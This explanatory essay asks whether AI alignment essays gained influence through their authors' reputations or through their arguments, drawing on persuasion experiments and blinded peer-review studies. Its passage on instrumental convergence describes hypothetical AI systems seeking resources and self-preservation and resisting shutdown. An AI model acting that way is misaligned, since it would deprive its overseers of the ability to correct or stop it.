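# Author reputation and argument quality in the influence of AI alignment writing

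## What does it mean to say an alignment essay succeeded because of its author?

AI alignment is both the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend and the research field that works on it. The field is young, and much of its thinking first appeared in essays, reports and forum posts outside academic journals. A fairly small group of people wrote the best-known ones. Some readers attribute the influence of those texts to good reasoning. Others suspect that much of it came from reputation, the standing an author has with readers before they read the text.

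A large share of this writing appears on three websites. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 so that people who liked his blog posts on reasoning could discuss them, according to *New User's Guide to LessWrong*, written by the site's lead moderator. The site still describes its subject as rationality, though one commenter on the guide objected that most of the posts are now about AI. The LessWrong team also runs the Alignment Forum, which opened in 2018 and is much harder to join. In 2021 its introductory FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, said that 50 to 100 people could post there without review. The EA Forum belongs to the effective altruism movement, whose members are "working to do the most good", according to the forum's welcome page, *New start here*. On all three sites, readers vote, and the weighted votes add up to a score called karma.

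A few authors recur. Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences, a long series of posts that LessWrong still recommends to newcomers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a general audience. Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center and wrote *Iterated Amplification*, one of four series that the Alignment Forum recommended to beginners. Ajeya Cotra wrote a 2020 report forecasting when AI might transform the economy and now assesses loss-of-control risks at METR, which evaluates AI systems. Holden Karnofsky co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a series of essays on why this century may be unusually important, and now works at the AI company Anthropic.

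Instrumental convergence, an idea that runs through much of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's work, is the claim that agents with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. A system that proves theorems and one that sells shoes would both do better with more computing power, and neither could finish its job if someone switched it off. Many people in the field accept some version of this claim. Did they accept it because the reasoning is good, or because it came from Bostrom and Yudkowsky?

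### The same text under another name

Saying that an alignment essay succeeded because of its author means that the same essay, word for word, would have had less uptake under another name. Uptake here covers whether people read the essay, approve of it, cite it, and use it in research or decisions.

Write U(t, a) for the uptake of text t when it appears under the name a. The effect of the name is then

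U(t, known author) − U(t, unknown author),

with every word of t held fixed. The effect of the argument is the mirror image, U(t, a) − U(t′, a), where t′ defends the same conclusion with worse reasons and the name stays put. History rarely offers either comparison. What it usually offers is one essay by a famous person and a different essay by someone obscure, so that the text and the name change together.

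Occasionally an accident reveals the effect of an author's name. In *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, Simcoe and Waguespack (2009) retell a story from the sociologist Robert Merton about Lord Rayleigh, who won the 1904 Nobel Prize in Physics. Rayleigh's name had somehow come off one of his manuscripts, and the committee rejected the paper, thinking its author was a crank. When the members learned who had written it, they found that it had merit.

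In *[Meta] anonymous merit or public status*, a LessWrong user suggested that the site deliberately hide every author's name for some weeks and count only the votes from that period. If well-known authors scored about as well as before, that would mean readers had been judging each post separately. Nobody has run the experiment. Even with names hidden, regular readers can recognise a familiar style, and votes over a few weeks would measure only a small part of an essay's uptake.

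One reply concerns the definition itself. The commenter argued that many posts belong to a series or continue a discussion from elsewhere, so a reader needs the author's earlier work to evaluate the new post. Removing the name therefore removes information as well as prestige. In *Philosophy, Bullshit, and Peer Review*, the philosopher Neil Levy goes further. He holds that the quality of a text is partly relational, and that who wrote it can rationally affect how good a reader takes it to be. If he is right, even a large difference between the two uptakes would not prove that readers were biased. The definition still works, because it measures how much the name mattered and leaves open whether it should have. People who argue about the influence of famous authors often confuse those two questions.

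### Four routes from a name to uptake

An author's name can make an essay more influential because more people read it, because readers judge it more kindly or interpret its unclear passages more charitably, or because the author has colleagues and funders who act on it. These can all happen at once, but they have different remedies and produce different evidence.

Most simply, an author's reputation can bring an essay more readers without making anyone think better of its argument. Someone with half an hour to spare sensibly picks an author whose last five posts they enjoyed. The design of the forums adds to this advantage. Under the Alignment Forum's 2021 rules, members' posts appeared immediately, while outsiders' submissions could wait a few days for review. EA Forum moderators often move newcomers' first posts to a section that the front page hides by default, because the posts break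 one of the forum's norms.

When people complain about status, they usually mean that readers judge a claim more kindly because of who wrote it. This happens through source credibility, which is how expert and trustworthy readers take an author to be. If two readers understand a claim in the same way, the one who trusts the author more will believe it more. Levy describes an experiment by Hoogeveen and colleagues in which more than 10,000 people in 24 countries rated computer-generated gibberish. Participants found it more credible when it was attributed to a scientist than when the same words were attributed to a spiritual leader, and even religious participants tended to do so. Because gibberish contains no reasons, the experiment isolates the effect of the source, but it is a poor guide to how large that effect would be for an alignment essay, which does contain reasons. Levy sees nothing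 wrong with trusting credible sources in general, because most people cannot check scientific claims and so do well to trust specialists on their own subject. The extreme case is deference, which means adopting a belief because someone else holds it, without having checked the reasons. Surveys have tried to measure how common deference is in the field.

Charitable interpretation differs from kinder judgment because the author's name changes what the reader thinks the text means. An essay on instrumental convergence might contain the sentence "a capable system will resist shutdown". If the author is unfamiliar, a reader may take "will" literally, think of a chess program that lets anyone close the window, and stop reading. If the author is Bostrom, the same reader may assume that he has thought of chess programs, and supply the missing conditions: the system plans ahead, it has a goal that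 shutdown would frustrate, and nothing else in its design outweighs that goal. The charitable reading gives the reader a better argument than the hostile one, but part of that argument is the reader's own.

Levy thinks small differences in charity of this kind can decide whether a reviewer rejects a paper or asks for revisions. Sperber (2010), in *The Guru Effect*, is more critical of the charity shown to intellectual gurus, whose readers too often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp". When many readers do this together, he argues, their admiration can escalate out of proportion to the work. The two accounts differ over whether the author has earned the extra effort. Very often the reader can't tell, because a gap in the text looks the same whether or not the author could have filled it.

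An idea can also take effect through an author's colleagues and funders, without persuading readers at large. Karnofsky was chief executive, and later co-chief executive, of Open Philanthropy, which the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky* profile ranks among the largest philanthropic funders of AI risk reduction since 2015. At Anthropic he works on the design of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the dangers of more capable models. Cotra led Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety programme in 2024, according to her METR staff page, *Ajeya Cotra*. The funder, since renamed Coefficient Giving, directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, including AI, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). People in such posts can turn an idea into grants or company policy, which an unknown essayist with the same idea cannot do. Their job histories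 show that Karnofsky and Cotra had this route to influence, but not that any particular essay took effect through it.

### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 people read an essay by a known author, 100 people read the same essay under an unknown name, and 10% of each group adopt its central idea. The known author gains 100 adopters and the unknown author gains 10. The name accounts for the whole tenfold difference by attracting more readers, even though every adopter was responding to the argument and no reader showed any bias in judging it.

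Suppose the author's name also affects readers' judgment, so that 15% of the known author's readers adopt the idea instead of 10%. Then 150 people adopt it from the known author and 10 from the unknown one. This fifteenfold gap is the product of a factor of 10 from readership and a factor of 1.5 from judgment. Another commenter on the anonymity proposal said that any such test should control for the number of views. That is the right correction for testing whether readers are fair, but it would leave out the factor of 10 from readership and measure only the factor of 1.5.

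Going back to equal treatment, suppose a weaker version of the essay would persuade only 2% of its readers.

| | Strong argument (10% adopt) | Weak argument (2% adopt) |
|---|---|---|
| Known author (1,000 readers) | 100 adopters | 20 adopters |
| Unknown author (100 readers) | 10 adopters | 2 adopters |

The essay with both a well-known author and a strong argument had 100 adopters. Removing the author's name would lose 90 of them, and keeping the name but weakening the argument would lose 80. One person can therefore correctly say that 90% of the success depended on the author, and another that 80% depended on the argument. The percentages add up to more than 100 because the two causes multiply. In a case like this, an essay's influence can't be split into a reputation share and an argument share, although each effect is definite when measured separately.

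The example assumes that both audiences are equally easy to persuade. A famous author's extra 900 readers might be harder to persuade if they are casual browsers, or easier if they are admirers.

An effect much like the readership effect appeared at the Internet Engineering Task Force, a volunteer body that writes technical standards for the internet. It announced each new proposal by email, and between 2000 and 2003 its clerical staff often typed "et al." in place of authors' names when they were busy. Simcoe and Waguespack studied proposals where the missing name belonged to a working-group chair, a role roughly like a journal editor's. Proposals announced in a busy week might do worse anyway, so they subtracted the drop when "et al." hid less prominent names.

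Among 3,719 individual submissions, those with a chair's name visible had a publication rate about 10 percentage points higher, against a base rate of 5.5%. Hiding the name reduced that gap by 6.6 points. The later journal version, *Status, Quality, and Attention*, estimates that names could explain up to three-quarters of the gap.

But the first page of every proposal still listed all the authors. Simcoe and Waguespack think the names mostly drew attention. Proposals with a visible chair came up on more mailing lists, and early discussion helps authors improve a draft. They concede that they can't tell what recipients inferred from a name, which might have suggested quality, political clout, or just that others were likely to be paying attention. The chair result also rests on 127 proposals with a hidden chair, and the readers were engineers looking at protocols. The study is only an analogy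 for alignment writing, but it makes it plausible that a name can matter a great deal before anyone has weighed an argument.

### Why the record alone cannot answer the question

Prominent authors get high scores on LessWrong. In *Is LessWrong a classic style intellectual world*, a user thought that certain high-status authors scored well beyond the value of what they wrote, and noticed that even posts these authors called low quality scored above average. The user acknowledged that these authors might always have something valuable to say, or might misjudge their own posts. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the authors' status or the quality of their posts explains the result.

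Reputation is hard to separate from argument quality because authors earn reputations by making good arguments. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours opened its podcast interview with Cotra by discussing her "strong track record for identifying key AI issues". A listener who trusts her next argument because of that record is relying on her reputation, which is partly based on her earlier arguments. So famous authors would write more of the influential essays even if nobody looked at bylines.

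Simcoe and Waguespack also examined 1,326 drafts from internet engineers' working groups, which got closer scrutiny and had a far better chance of publication. Chairs' drafts did better than other people's, and by a wider margin than among the individual submissions, but hiding the chair's name made practically no difference. Someone with only the publication record could easily have made the mistake of crediting the chairs' names for their success.

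Reputation can also improve an essay's quality, because a known author gets more comments on drafts. In Yudkowsky's case, even the audience is hard to separate from the author, because LessWrong began with people who already liked his writing. The forum would not have existed without those readers, so we cannot simply imagine the Sequences being posted there under a stranger's name.

### Grading arguments about systems that do not yet exist

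A statistician would try to measure argument quality and hold it constant. Argument quality means how well a text's reasons support its conclusion, judged without regard to its author. Some fields have decent stand-ins for it, such as whether a proof checks out or a drug works in the next trial. But alignment essays tend to make claims about systems far more capable than any that existed at the time, so readers had to decide what to believe before there was anything to test.

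Waiting to see whether an essay's conclusion comes true is of limited help in judging its argument, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. A forecast that an event has a 20% chance of happening is also compatible with either result. Many of the claims are conditional, such as "if developers build such a system without a certain safeguard, it will seek power". Developers who take the essay seriously will add the safeguard, so the prediction will not be tested.

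Hindsight can at least expose gaps in an argument. Fast takeoff is the idea that AI would go from modest to overwhelming ability very quickly. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that high confidence in fast takeoff was unreasonable in the early and mid 2000s, because its proponents had not yet addressed many possible arguments for a slower course. Part of its evidence is that a number of people moved towards the slower view once somebody wrote those arguments down. This judgment is about the reasons people had, so it doesn't depend on how takeoff actually goes. But early readers couldn't have made it the same way, because it relies on essays that other people wrote years later.

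That leaves expert opinion and citations, and reputation can influence both. At the Internet Engineering Task Force, later standards documents cited chairs' published proposals more often than other people's. US patents, whose authors had less stake in the community's status hierarchy, showed no clear difference. Expert opinion in alignment has a similar problem, because the people best qualified to grade an old essay on instrumental convergence have mostly read Bostrom and Yudkowsky already and would recognize whose argument it was even with the name removed.

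## What do persuasion experiments show about source and argument?

Experimenters can give two groups of readers the same text under different authors' names, a comparison that the history of alignment writing rarely allows. Psychologists have run such experiments since the mid-twentieth century, mostly with students and on subjects such as university exams and household goods. None of the experiments described here used an alignment essay, so they apply to alignment only by analogy, but they help explain when and how an author's name changes a reader's mind.

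### The same article under a trusted and a distrusted name

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale history students a booklet of four short articles. One was about whether anyone could yet build a workable atomic submarine, and the others were about antihistamines, a steel shortage and the future of cinemas. Each article ended with the name of its supposed author or publication. For the submarine article, some students saw the name of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others saw *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, on the identical text. In a questionnaire five days earlier, about 94% of the class had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, and about 1% had rated *Pravda* trustworthy. Every article also came in two versions that drew opposite conclusions from much the same facts, and either name could appear on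 either version.

Hovland and Weiss counted how often students moved towards an article's position and subtracted how often they moved away. The net figure was 23.0% of readings for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. The 61 students who attended all three sessions provided 122 readings for each kind of source.

The students learned the facts about equally well whether or not they trusted the source, scoring 84.0% on a quiz about the trusted articles and 81.5% on the distrusted ones. But among students who already agreed with an article's position, 71.7% thought the facts justified the conclusion when they trusted the source, compared with 51.2% when they didn't. Among students who disagreed or were undecided, the figures were 50.0% and 36.7%. A student's earlier opinion therefore affected their judgment of the argument about as much as the source did. Anyone who uses reader ratings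 to measure argument quality has to account for both effects.

Four weeks later, Hovland and Weiss asked the same questions again.

| Net opinion change since before reading | Right after reading | Four weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted source | 23.0% | 12.3% |
| Distrusted source | 6.6% | 14.0% |

The gap in agreement between trusted and distrusted sources had disappeared. Hovland and Weiss suggest that people learn and forget an article's content at the same rate whoever wrote it, but at first refuse to accept what a distrusted source tells them. Over the following weeks they stop connecting the content with its source, and the resistance fades. Psychologists call the delayed rise in agreement a sleeper effect. Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues distinguish it from a relative sleeper effect, in which agreement with the trusted source falls while agreement with the distrusted one stays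 the same. In the Yale averages, agreement with distrusted sources rose by 7.4 points. However, Hovland and Weiss reported a significance test only for the 18.1-point difference between the two groups' changes, so the rise is less certain than the closing of the gap.

There are reasons to doubt that reputation gives alignment ideas only a short-lived boost and that their influence then depends on content alone. The Yale students learned the source after reading, which makes a sleeper effect more likely, whereas readers of a forum post see the author's name at the top. Hovland and Weiss also expected no sleeper effect when people associate a position so closely with a person that they think of both together. Many alignment readers probably can't think of instrumental convergence without thinking of Bostrom or Yudkowsky, and every link to the original essay reminds them of its author.

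The comparison between Oppenheimer and *Pravda* is also more extreme than the one between a famous alignment researcher and an unknown one. Readers have no reason to distrust a stranger the way American students distrusted *Pravda* in 1951. Hovland and Weiss attributed the gap mainly to rejection of the bad sources, but noted that only a neutral baseline could test this explanation. If they were right, their experiment is better evidence for the harm of a bad reputation than for the benefit of a good one. And because the students read whatever was in the booklet, the experiment excludes any advantage that a famous author gains by attracting more readers.

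### When readers have a stake in the question

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model to explain why the source sometimes matters a great deal and sometimes hardly at all. They use "elaboration" to mean thinking through the arguments. People who take the central route to persuasion weigh the reasons and change their minds if the reasons hold up. Those who take the peripheral route rely on a simple cue, such as the speaker's credentials. The model predicts that people take the central route when they are motivated and able to think about the issue.

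Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested the claim about motivation. They played 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri a recording in favour of requiring every student to pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. Half the students heard that the requirement might start the following year, so that they would have to take the exam themselves, and the other half heard that it might start in ten years. Half believed that the recording was based on a report by the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, led by a Princeton professor, and half believed that it was based on a report by a class at a local high school.

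The message also had a strong and a weak version, equally long and with eight arguments each. The strong version offered statistics and other data, including a claim that such exams had reversed falling test scores at other universities. The weak version relied on opinions and anecdotes, such as one about a friend of the author's who had taken a comprehensive exam and now held a prestigious academic post.

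The table gives the students' average agreement with the proposal on a standardised scale, where one point is roughly one standard deviation. A group of 18 students who heard no recording averaged −0.18.

| | Carnegie Commission | High school class |
|---|---|---|
| Exam next year, strong arguments | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Exam next year, weak arguments | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| Exam in ten years, strong arguments | 0.40 | −0.12 |
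| Exam in ten years, weak arguments | 0.25 | −0.64 |

When the exam might affect them, students who heard the strong arguments scored about 1.1 points higher than those who heard the weak ones, and the better source added only about 0.1 points. When the exam could not affect them, strong arguments added about 0.3 points and the better source about 0.7. These students also agreed more with the Commission's weak arguments than with the high school class's strong ones, although that difference could be due to chance.

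Chaiken (1980) found a similar pattern a year earlier. Students read an interview with a university administrator who had either praised or insulted undergraduates, and who gave either two or six arguments for a policy. Students who expected to discuss the policy later responded to the arguments, while the others responded to how likeable he was. Petty and colleagues objected that a reader can notice that six arguments are more than two without judging any of them, so they kept the number at eight and varied the quality.

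Their experiment compared a large difference in arguments with a small difference in sources, so it doesn't show that arguments in general outweigh credentials for people with a stake in the question. On an 11-point scale, students rated the strong arguments 8.9 and the weak ones 4.5, but they rated the Commission's qualifications 6.8 and the high school class's 5.7. A more impressive expert might have done better even among students who faced the exam. The difference between the two groups in how much the source mattered was also barely statistically significant (F = 3.92, with about 3.91 needed).

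In the same ratings, students who heard strong arguments scored the speaker's qualifications at 7.6, and students who heard weak ones scored them at 4.9. Good arguments therefore raised the source's standing more than the Carnegie Commission's name did. A single recording produced this effect, and a writer who publishes good arguments for ten years has many more chances to build a reputation in the same way.

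### Careful readers and ambiguous arguments

An experiment on a telephone answering machine gives a reason to doubt that alignment researchers would look past an author's name and judge the argument. The exam experiment might suggest that they would, because they often stake their careers on these questions.

It tested the heuristic-systematic model, which Shelly Chaiken developed separately from Petty and Cacioppo's. Heuristic processing means applying a shortcut such as "experts are usually right", and systematic processing means working through the information. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2012) explain in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing* that the amount of effort depends on the gap between how confident a person is and how confident they want to be. People use shortcuts first, because they take less effort, and process systematically only if the gap remains. Chaiken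 and Ledgerwood think this model differs from the elaboration likelihood model mainly in allowing both kinds of processing to happen at once and affect each other. In 1981, though, Petty and colleagues wrote only that one influence or the other was the "primary" one, and did not rule out a mixture.

In *Heuristic Processing Can Bias Systematic Processing*, Chaiken and Maheswaran (1994) asked people to evaluate a new answering machine, the XT-100. They told some participants that they were in a small group, that their opinions would carry a lot of weight, and that the machine would be sold in their area. They told the others that they were in a large group, that individual opinions didn't matter, and that the machine would be sold elsewhere.

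Everyone then read a favourable description of the machine, supposedly from either *Consumer Reports*, an independent product-testing magazine, or a promotional pamphlet by the discount chain Kmart. The arguments were strong, weak, or an ambiguous mixture of the two. Afterwards participants gave their opinion of the machine and listed the thoughts they had while reading.

Participants who thought their opinion didn't matter relied on the source and ignored the quality of the arguments. Those who thought it did matter responded to the arguments when these were clearly strong or clearly weak. For them, the source had no effect if the arguments contradicted the impression it gave, as when *Consumer Reports* offered weak ones, but it had an additional effect if the two agreed.

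Motivated participants who read the ambiguous description differed from both groups. They worked through the arguments, but the source influenced how they interpreted them. Their thoughts about the machine were more favourable when the source was *Consumer Reports* than when it was Kmart. These thoughts affected their opinion of the machine, and the source also affected it directly.

When the evidence was unclear, the source therefore still influenced people who read carefully, but in a different way. Such readers could truthfully say that they had examined the arguments and found them good, and neither they nor an interviewer would easily notice how the name had affected their judgment. The experiment deliberately produced something close to the charitable interpretation that Levy and Sperber discuss.

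Relying on the source can be reasonable. *Consumer Reports* is probably a better guide to answering machines than a shop's pamphlet, and a trustworthy source should count for more when the arguments are inconclusive. Suppose a reader starts out undecided, and the author's good record makes a claim three times as likely to be true as false. If the arguments favour the claim by 20 to 1, taking the author's record into account raises the reader's confidence from about 95% to 98%. If the arguments are evenly balanced, confidence rises from 50% to 75%.

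The reader makes a mistake if they count the author's record twice. Impressed by the author, they may read the balanced arguments as favouring the claim by 2 to 1, then multiply that by the 3 to 1 they already allow for the author. This gives 6 to 1, or about 86%, and they believe that part of that confidence came from the arguments. The numbers are invented, but Chaiken and Maheswaran did find both effects in the same group of people. They did not test whether anyone's final opinion was more favourable than the evidence and the source together warranted.

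Motivated people can also be more careful about which cues they trust. Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe an experiment by Darke and colleagues in which students learned that 80% of their fellow students supported or opposed a compulsory exam, but read no arguments about it. Students who would have to take the exam gave more weight to a poll of 1,000 people than to a poll of ten, while students it could not affect treated the two polls alike. Someone who reads alignment essays for a living may similarly distinguish an author with a good record on the exact question from one who is merely well known. Even so, the motivated students came up with their own thoughts in favour of the majority's side.

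### How large and how reliable are these effects?

*Source Effects in Communication and Persuasion Research* (Wilson and Sherrell, 1993) combined the results of many experiments. On average, varying the source explained 9% of the variation in the results. If half the readers get a trusted source and half get a distrusted one, this corresponds to a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations between the two groups. Assuming that opinions follow a bell curve, a random reader from the trusted-source group will be more persuaded than a random reader from the other group about 67% of the time.

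But the 9% covers only studies that reported significant findings. Including experiments where the source made no detectable difference would lower the average, so the figure is best treated as an upper estimate. It also depends on which sources the experimenters compared. Two sources as different in credibility as Oppenheimer and *Pravda* will produce a larger effect than two researchers from similar institutes.

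The idea that people who think harder respond more to the arguments has had mixed success in replications. An early experiment found that people with a high "need for cognition", meaning that they enjoy effortful thinking, were more sensitive to the difference between strong and weak arguments. Many Labs 3, a large collaboration that repeated well-known psychology experiments, tested this on 2,365 people. According to FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, a page in a catalogue of replications, participants found the strong arguments more compelling, and argument strength explained about 3% of the variation. But the difference was not reliably larger for people who enjoy thinking, as it had been in the original study.

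Petty and Cacioppo replied that the replication had limitations. Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) tested some of these and found the original pattern with a revised procedure but not with the one from Many Labs 3. The replicators then used the revised procedure with 1,219 people at nine sites. *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* reports that the pattern appeared but was much smaller than Luttrell, Petty and Xu had found, with f² = 0.025, just above the conventional threshold of 0.02 for a small effect. The pattern is probably real, but it is weak, and one success with the revised procedure doesn't prove that the old procedure caused the earlier failure.

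This dispute is about arguments and personality, and it does not affect the finding that people believe trusted sources more. It does weaken the case for expecting the alignment field to reward better arguments because its members love thinking. If enjoying thinking makes only a small difference to how well students tell good arguments from bad, it may not make a large difference among researchers.

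The trade-off between source and argument may also apply to fewer people than the exam experiment implies. Across the research as a whole, motivation and ability change how much the source matters only for people who have no prior opinion and cannot form one from the message itself. That is often true of newcomers to alignment, but not of people who have argued about the subject for years.

Wilson and Sherrell's 9% for the source can't be meaningfully compared with the 3% for arguments in Many Labs 3, so the figures don't show that names matter three times as much as reasons. The 9% leaves out experiments that found no significant effect, and the 3% comes from one replication with one set of arguments. Experimenters can also make either effect larger by choosing a better expert or a worse argument, and there is no common unit for comparing an improvement in reputation with an improvement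 in reasoning.

### What made the strong arguments strong?

Petty and colleagues first tested their arguments on other people. They chose the strong arguments from a pool that had produced mostly favourable thoughts, and the weak ones from a pool that had produced mostly counterarguments. A strong argument, in this sense, is one that readers like when they think about it, so it is unsurprising that people who think about strong arguments come to agree with them.

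The experiment has value despite the objection. Petty and colleagues found that the gap between strong and weak arguments was wide for students who faced the exam and narrow for the others, which they could not have learned from the pretest. That finding concerns when people use the content of a message, and it holds whatever the two sets of arguments are called.

But the experiment can't show that attentive people respond to how well the reasons support the conclusion, because readers can find an argument convincing even when its reasons are poor. The exam arguments that readers found stronger were also better supported, since test scores from several universities really are better evidence than one friend's career. In contrast, an essay might compare training an AI system to human evolution, and a reader might find this vivid and convincing even if the comparison fails at the crucial step.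 Another essay might give a sound proof that few readers can follow. Ordinary readers in a pretest would probably rate the first essay as strong and the second as weak. A researcher who then found that careful readers preferred the first would report that they had responded to argument quality.

Researchers can instead judge arguments by a standard that does not depend on whether readers were persuaded, such as whether a message cites its sources. *Argumentation Explicitness and Persuasive Effect* (1998) examines whether messages persuade more people when they cite the sources of their information. Citation is a weak measure of good reasoning, though, because a badly argued essay can have a long bibliography, and because a citation also lends the message some of the cited author's credibility.

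Another option would be to have expert judges grade the logic of each argument before anyone else read it, without knowing who wrote it. That would work for arguments about exam policy, but in alignment the judges would often disagree about the grades, and they might recognise the author from the argument.

### Which readers do alignment readers resemble?

None of these experiments tested alignment readers, so the comparison is an inference. Many alignment readers resemble the students who faced the exam, or the participants who thought their opinion of the XT-100 would count. Someone deciding which research problem to spend three years on has a strong reason to get it right. Someone skimming a popular essay has less reason to, and probably relies on the author's name in the same simple way as the unmotivated participants.

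The ambiguous version of the answering-machine experiment seems the closest match for the serious readers. An essay about systems that don't yet exist usually contains some good arguments and some doubtful ones, few of which anyone can test. In Chaiken's model, these readers want a lot of confidence because the stakes are high, and working through the essay may not give them enough. They would then naturally look to the author's reputation for the rest.

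Chaiken and Maheswaran's experiment differs in some respects from reading an alignment essay. They made their description ambiguous by mixing strong and weak arguments, whereas the meaning of an essay's central claim may itself be unclear. That ought to increase the influence of the author's name, but the experiment did not test it. However, their participants read one page about a product and then gave an opinion, while alignment researchers can return to an essay over months, read its critics and question the author in the comments. Any of these might correct a generous first reading. Researchers may also know enough to fill a gap in the argument. Better evidence of what experts do comes from people closer to the field, such as machine-learning researchers who rated alignment readings and reviewers who judged papers with the authors' names hidden.

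The comparison yields a testable prediction. If reputation influences careful readers only when an argument is ambiguous, an author's name should matter a good deal for an essay about how a future system would behave, and much less for a paper whose main result is an experiment that any competent reader can repeat.

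## Do experts judge the same paper differently under a different name?

Peer review can be used to test whether names influence people who know the subject and whose job is to judge the text. A journal or conference sends each submission to a few specialists, who recommend whether to publish it. These reviewers know who wrote the paper in single-blind review but not in double-blind review. Several groups have compared the two on real submissions in fields such as finance and computer science. The results therefore apply to alignment only by analogy, but the reviewers resemble alignment researchers more closely than students do.

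Robert Merton, who told the story about Lord Rayleigh, argued in 1968 that eminent scientists get too much credit for their work and unknown scientists get too little for comparable work. He called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have plenty receive more.

### A Nobel laureate and his unknown co-author

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance*, using a finance paper that Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua wrote together. Because they were coauthors, the journal could truthfully put either name on the paper. Smith won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economics in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations on Google Scholar at the end of 2021, while Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute, had 42. The journal's editor invited about 3,300 researchers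 to review the paper. Nobody had posted or presented it beforehand, so reviewers could not find out who wrote it by searching for the title.

The main comparison involves 313 reviewers who accepted an invitation that named no author. They then received a manuscript that named only Inoua, only Smith, or no author.

| Name on the manuscript | Reviews | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision or accept |
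|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65.3% | 24.8% | 9.9% |
| None | 110 | 48.2% | 28.2% | 23.6% |
| Smith | 102 | 22.5% | 18.6% | 58.8% |

Compared with the anonymous version, the laureate Smith's name lowered the rejection rate by about 26 percentage points, and the unknown Inoua's name raised it by about 17. Without the anonymous version, we would know only that the rejection rates for the two named versions differed by 43 points. Hovland and Weiss had no such baseline when they attributed the gap between Oppenheimer and *Pravda* mainly to distrust of *Pravda*, whereas here the well-known name had the larger effect.

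Reviewers also rated six statements about the paper, and they rated all six higher when the paper had Smith's name on it. The statements included that the data supported the conclusions and that the figures and tables were appropriate, although the figures and tables were identical in every copy. Huber and colleagues compare this to the halo effect, in which a good impression of a person spreads to qualities that the rater knows nothing about. Reviewers with more citations of their own were no less affected.

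Two more groups of reviewers saw a name in the invitation. Of those who replied, 38.5% agreed to review Smith's paper, 30.7% agreed when the invitation had no name, and 28.5% agreed to review Inoua's. The famous name attracted reviewers, but the unknown one did not measurably put them off, since the difference between 30.7% and 28.5% could easily be chance. Reviewers who knew from the start that the paper was Inoua's were more lenient than those who found out on opening it. Their recommendations were still harsher than those in the fully anonymous group, but not by a statistically significant margin, so the penalty for being unknown is less certain than the bonus for being famous.

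The experiment used a single paper and an extreme pair of authors, so it can't show how much a name matters in an ordinary case. The reviewers also knew they were in a study of peer review, though not what it varied.

### Five hundred conference papers

*Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports an experiment with a more ordinary range of authors, at the 2017 Web Search and Data Mining conference in computer science. The researchers randomly divided the conference's reviewers into two groups. Each of the 500 submissions went to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and institutions and two who could not.

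Reviewers at this conference first used titles and abstracts to bid on the papers they wanted to review. Those who also saw authors' names bid on an average of 19.9 papers, compared with 24.9 for those who did not see them. The table shows how much a famous author or institution multiplied the odds of a bid, and later of a positive score, when reviewers could see names. A famous author here is one with at least three earlier papers at the conference and at least 100 in a standard computer-science bibliography.

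| | Odds of a bid | Odds of a positive score |
|---|---|---|
| Famous author | × 1.07 (not significant) | × 1.63 |
| Top university | × 1.13 | × 1.58 |
| Top company | × 1.17 | × 2.10 |

For a paper with a 14% chance of a positive score, multiplying the odds by 1.63 raises the chance to about 21%. Only 81 papers had a famous author, so the true multiplier could plausibly be anywhere from 1.05 to 2.5. In the finance experiment, Smith's name multiplied the odds of avoiding rejection by about 3.2 compared with no name. Avoiding rejection isn't quite the same as getting a positive score, but it makes sense that a Nobel prize would influence reviewers more than a long list of conference papers.

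Reviewers who saw names chose papers from well-known institutions more often than reviewers who didn't. The author's fame had no detectable effect on which papers they chose, but it did affect their scores. Both groups gave similar scores on average, so the names seem to have shifted approval from some papers to others without making reviewers more generous overall.

This study faces a serious statistical objection. Famous authors may write better papers, so Tomkins and colleagues used the blind reviewers' scores to control for quality. But those scores were a noisy measure of quality, because two blind reviewers of the same paper often disagreed (the correlation between their scores was 0.38). Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019) show in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* that this noise can look like bias.

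Suppose famous authors' papers are one point better than strangers' papers on average, and half of the variation in blind scores within each group is noise. A famous author's paper and a stranger's paper both get a blind score halfway between the two averages. The famous author's paper probably had bad luck, and the best estimate of its true quality is 0.75 points above the strangers' average. The stranger's paper probably had good luck, and the best estimate of its true quality is 0.25 points above that average. New reviewers who ignored names would therefore tend to prefer the famous author's paper, and the test would count their preference as bias.

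Stelmakh and colleagues simulated reviews with no bias and found that the test could still report bias at least half the time, although its error rate should have been 5%. They also object that reviewers who saw names bid for different papers, so the two groups were not strictly comparable, a problem Tomkins and colleagues had acknowledged. Stelmakh and colleagues do not claim that the conference's reviewers were unbiased. The finance experiment avoids the first objection because everyone read the same paper. It is good evidence that a name can change an expert's judgment, but the size of the effect at the conference remains doubtful.

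### Getting a proposal noticed

Reviewers in both experiments were asked to read the paper, but engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force could ignore a proposal. About 80 new or revised drafts arrived each week, averaging 23 pages each. When the staff's use of "et al." in an announcement hid a working-group chair's name, the proposal was less likely to be published. Simcoe and Waguespack tried to find out whether this was because fewer people noticed the proposal or because people thought less of it.

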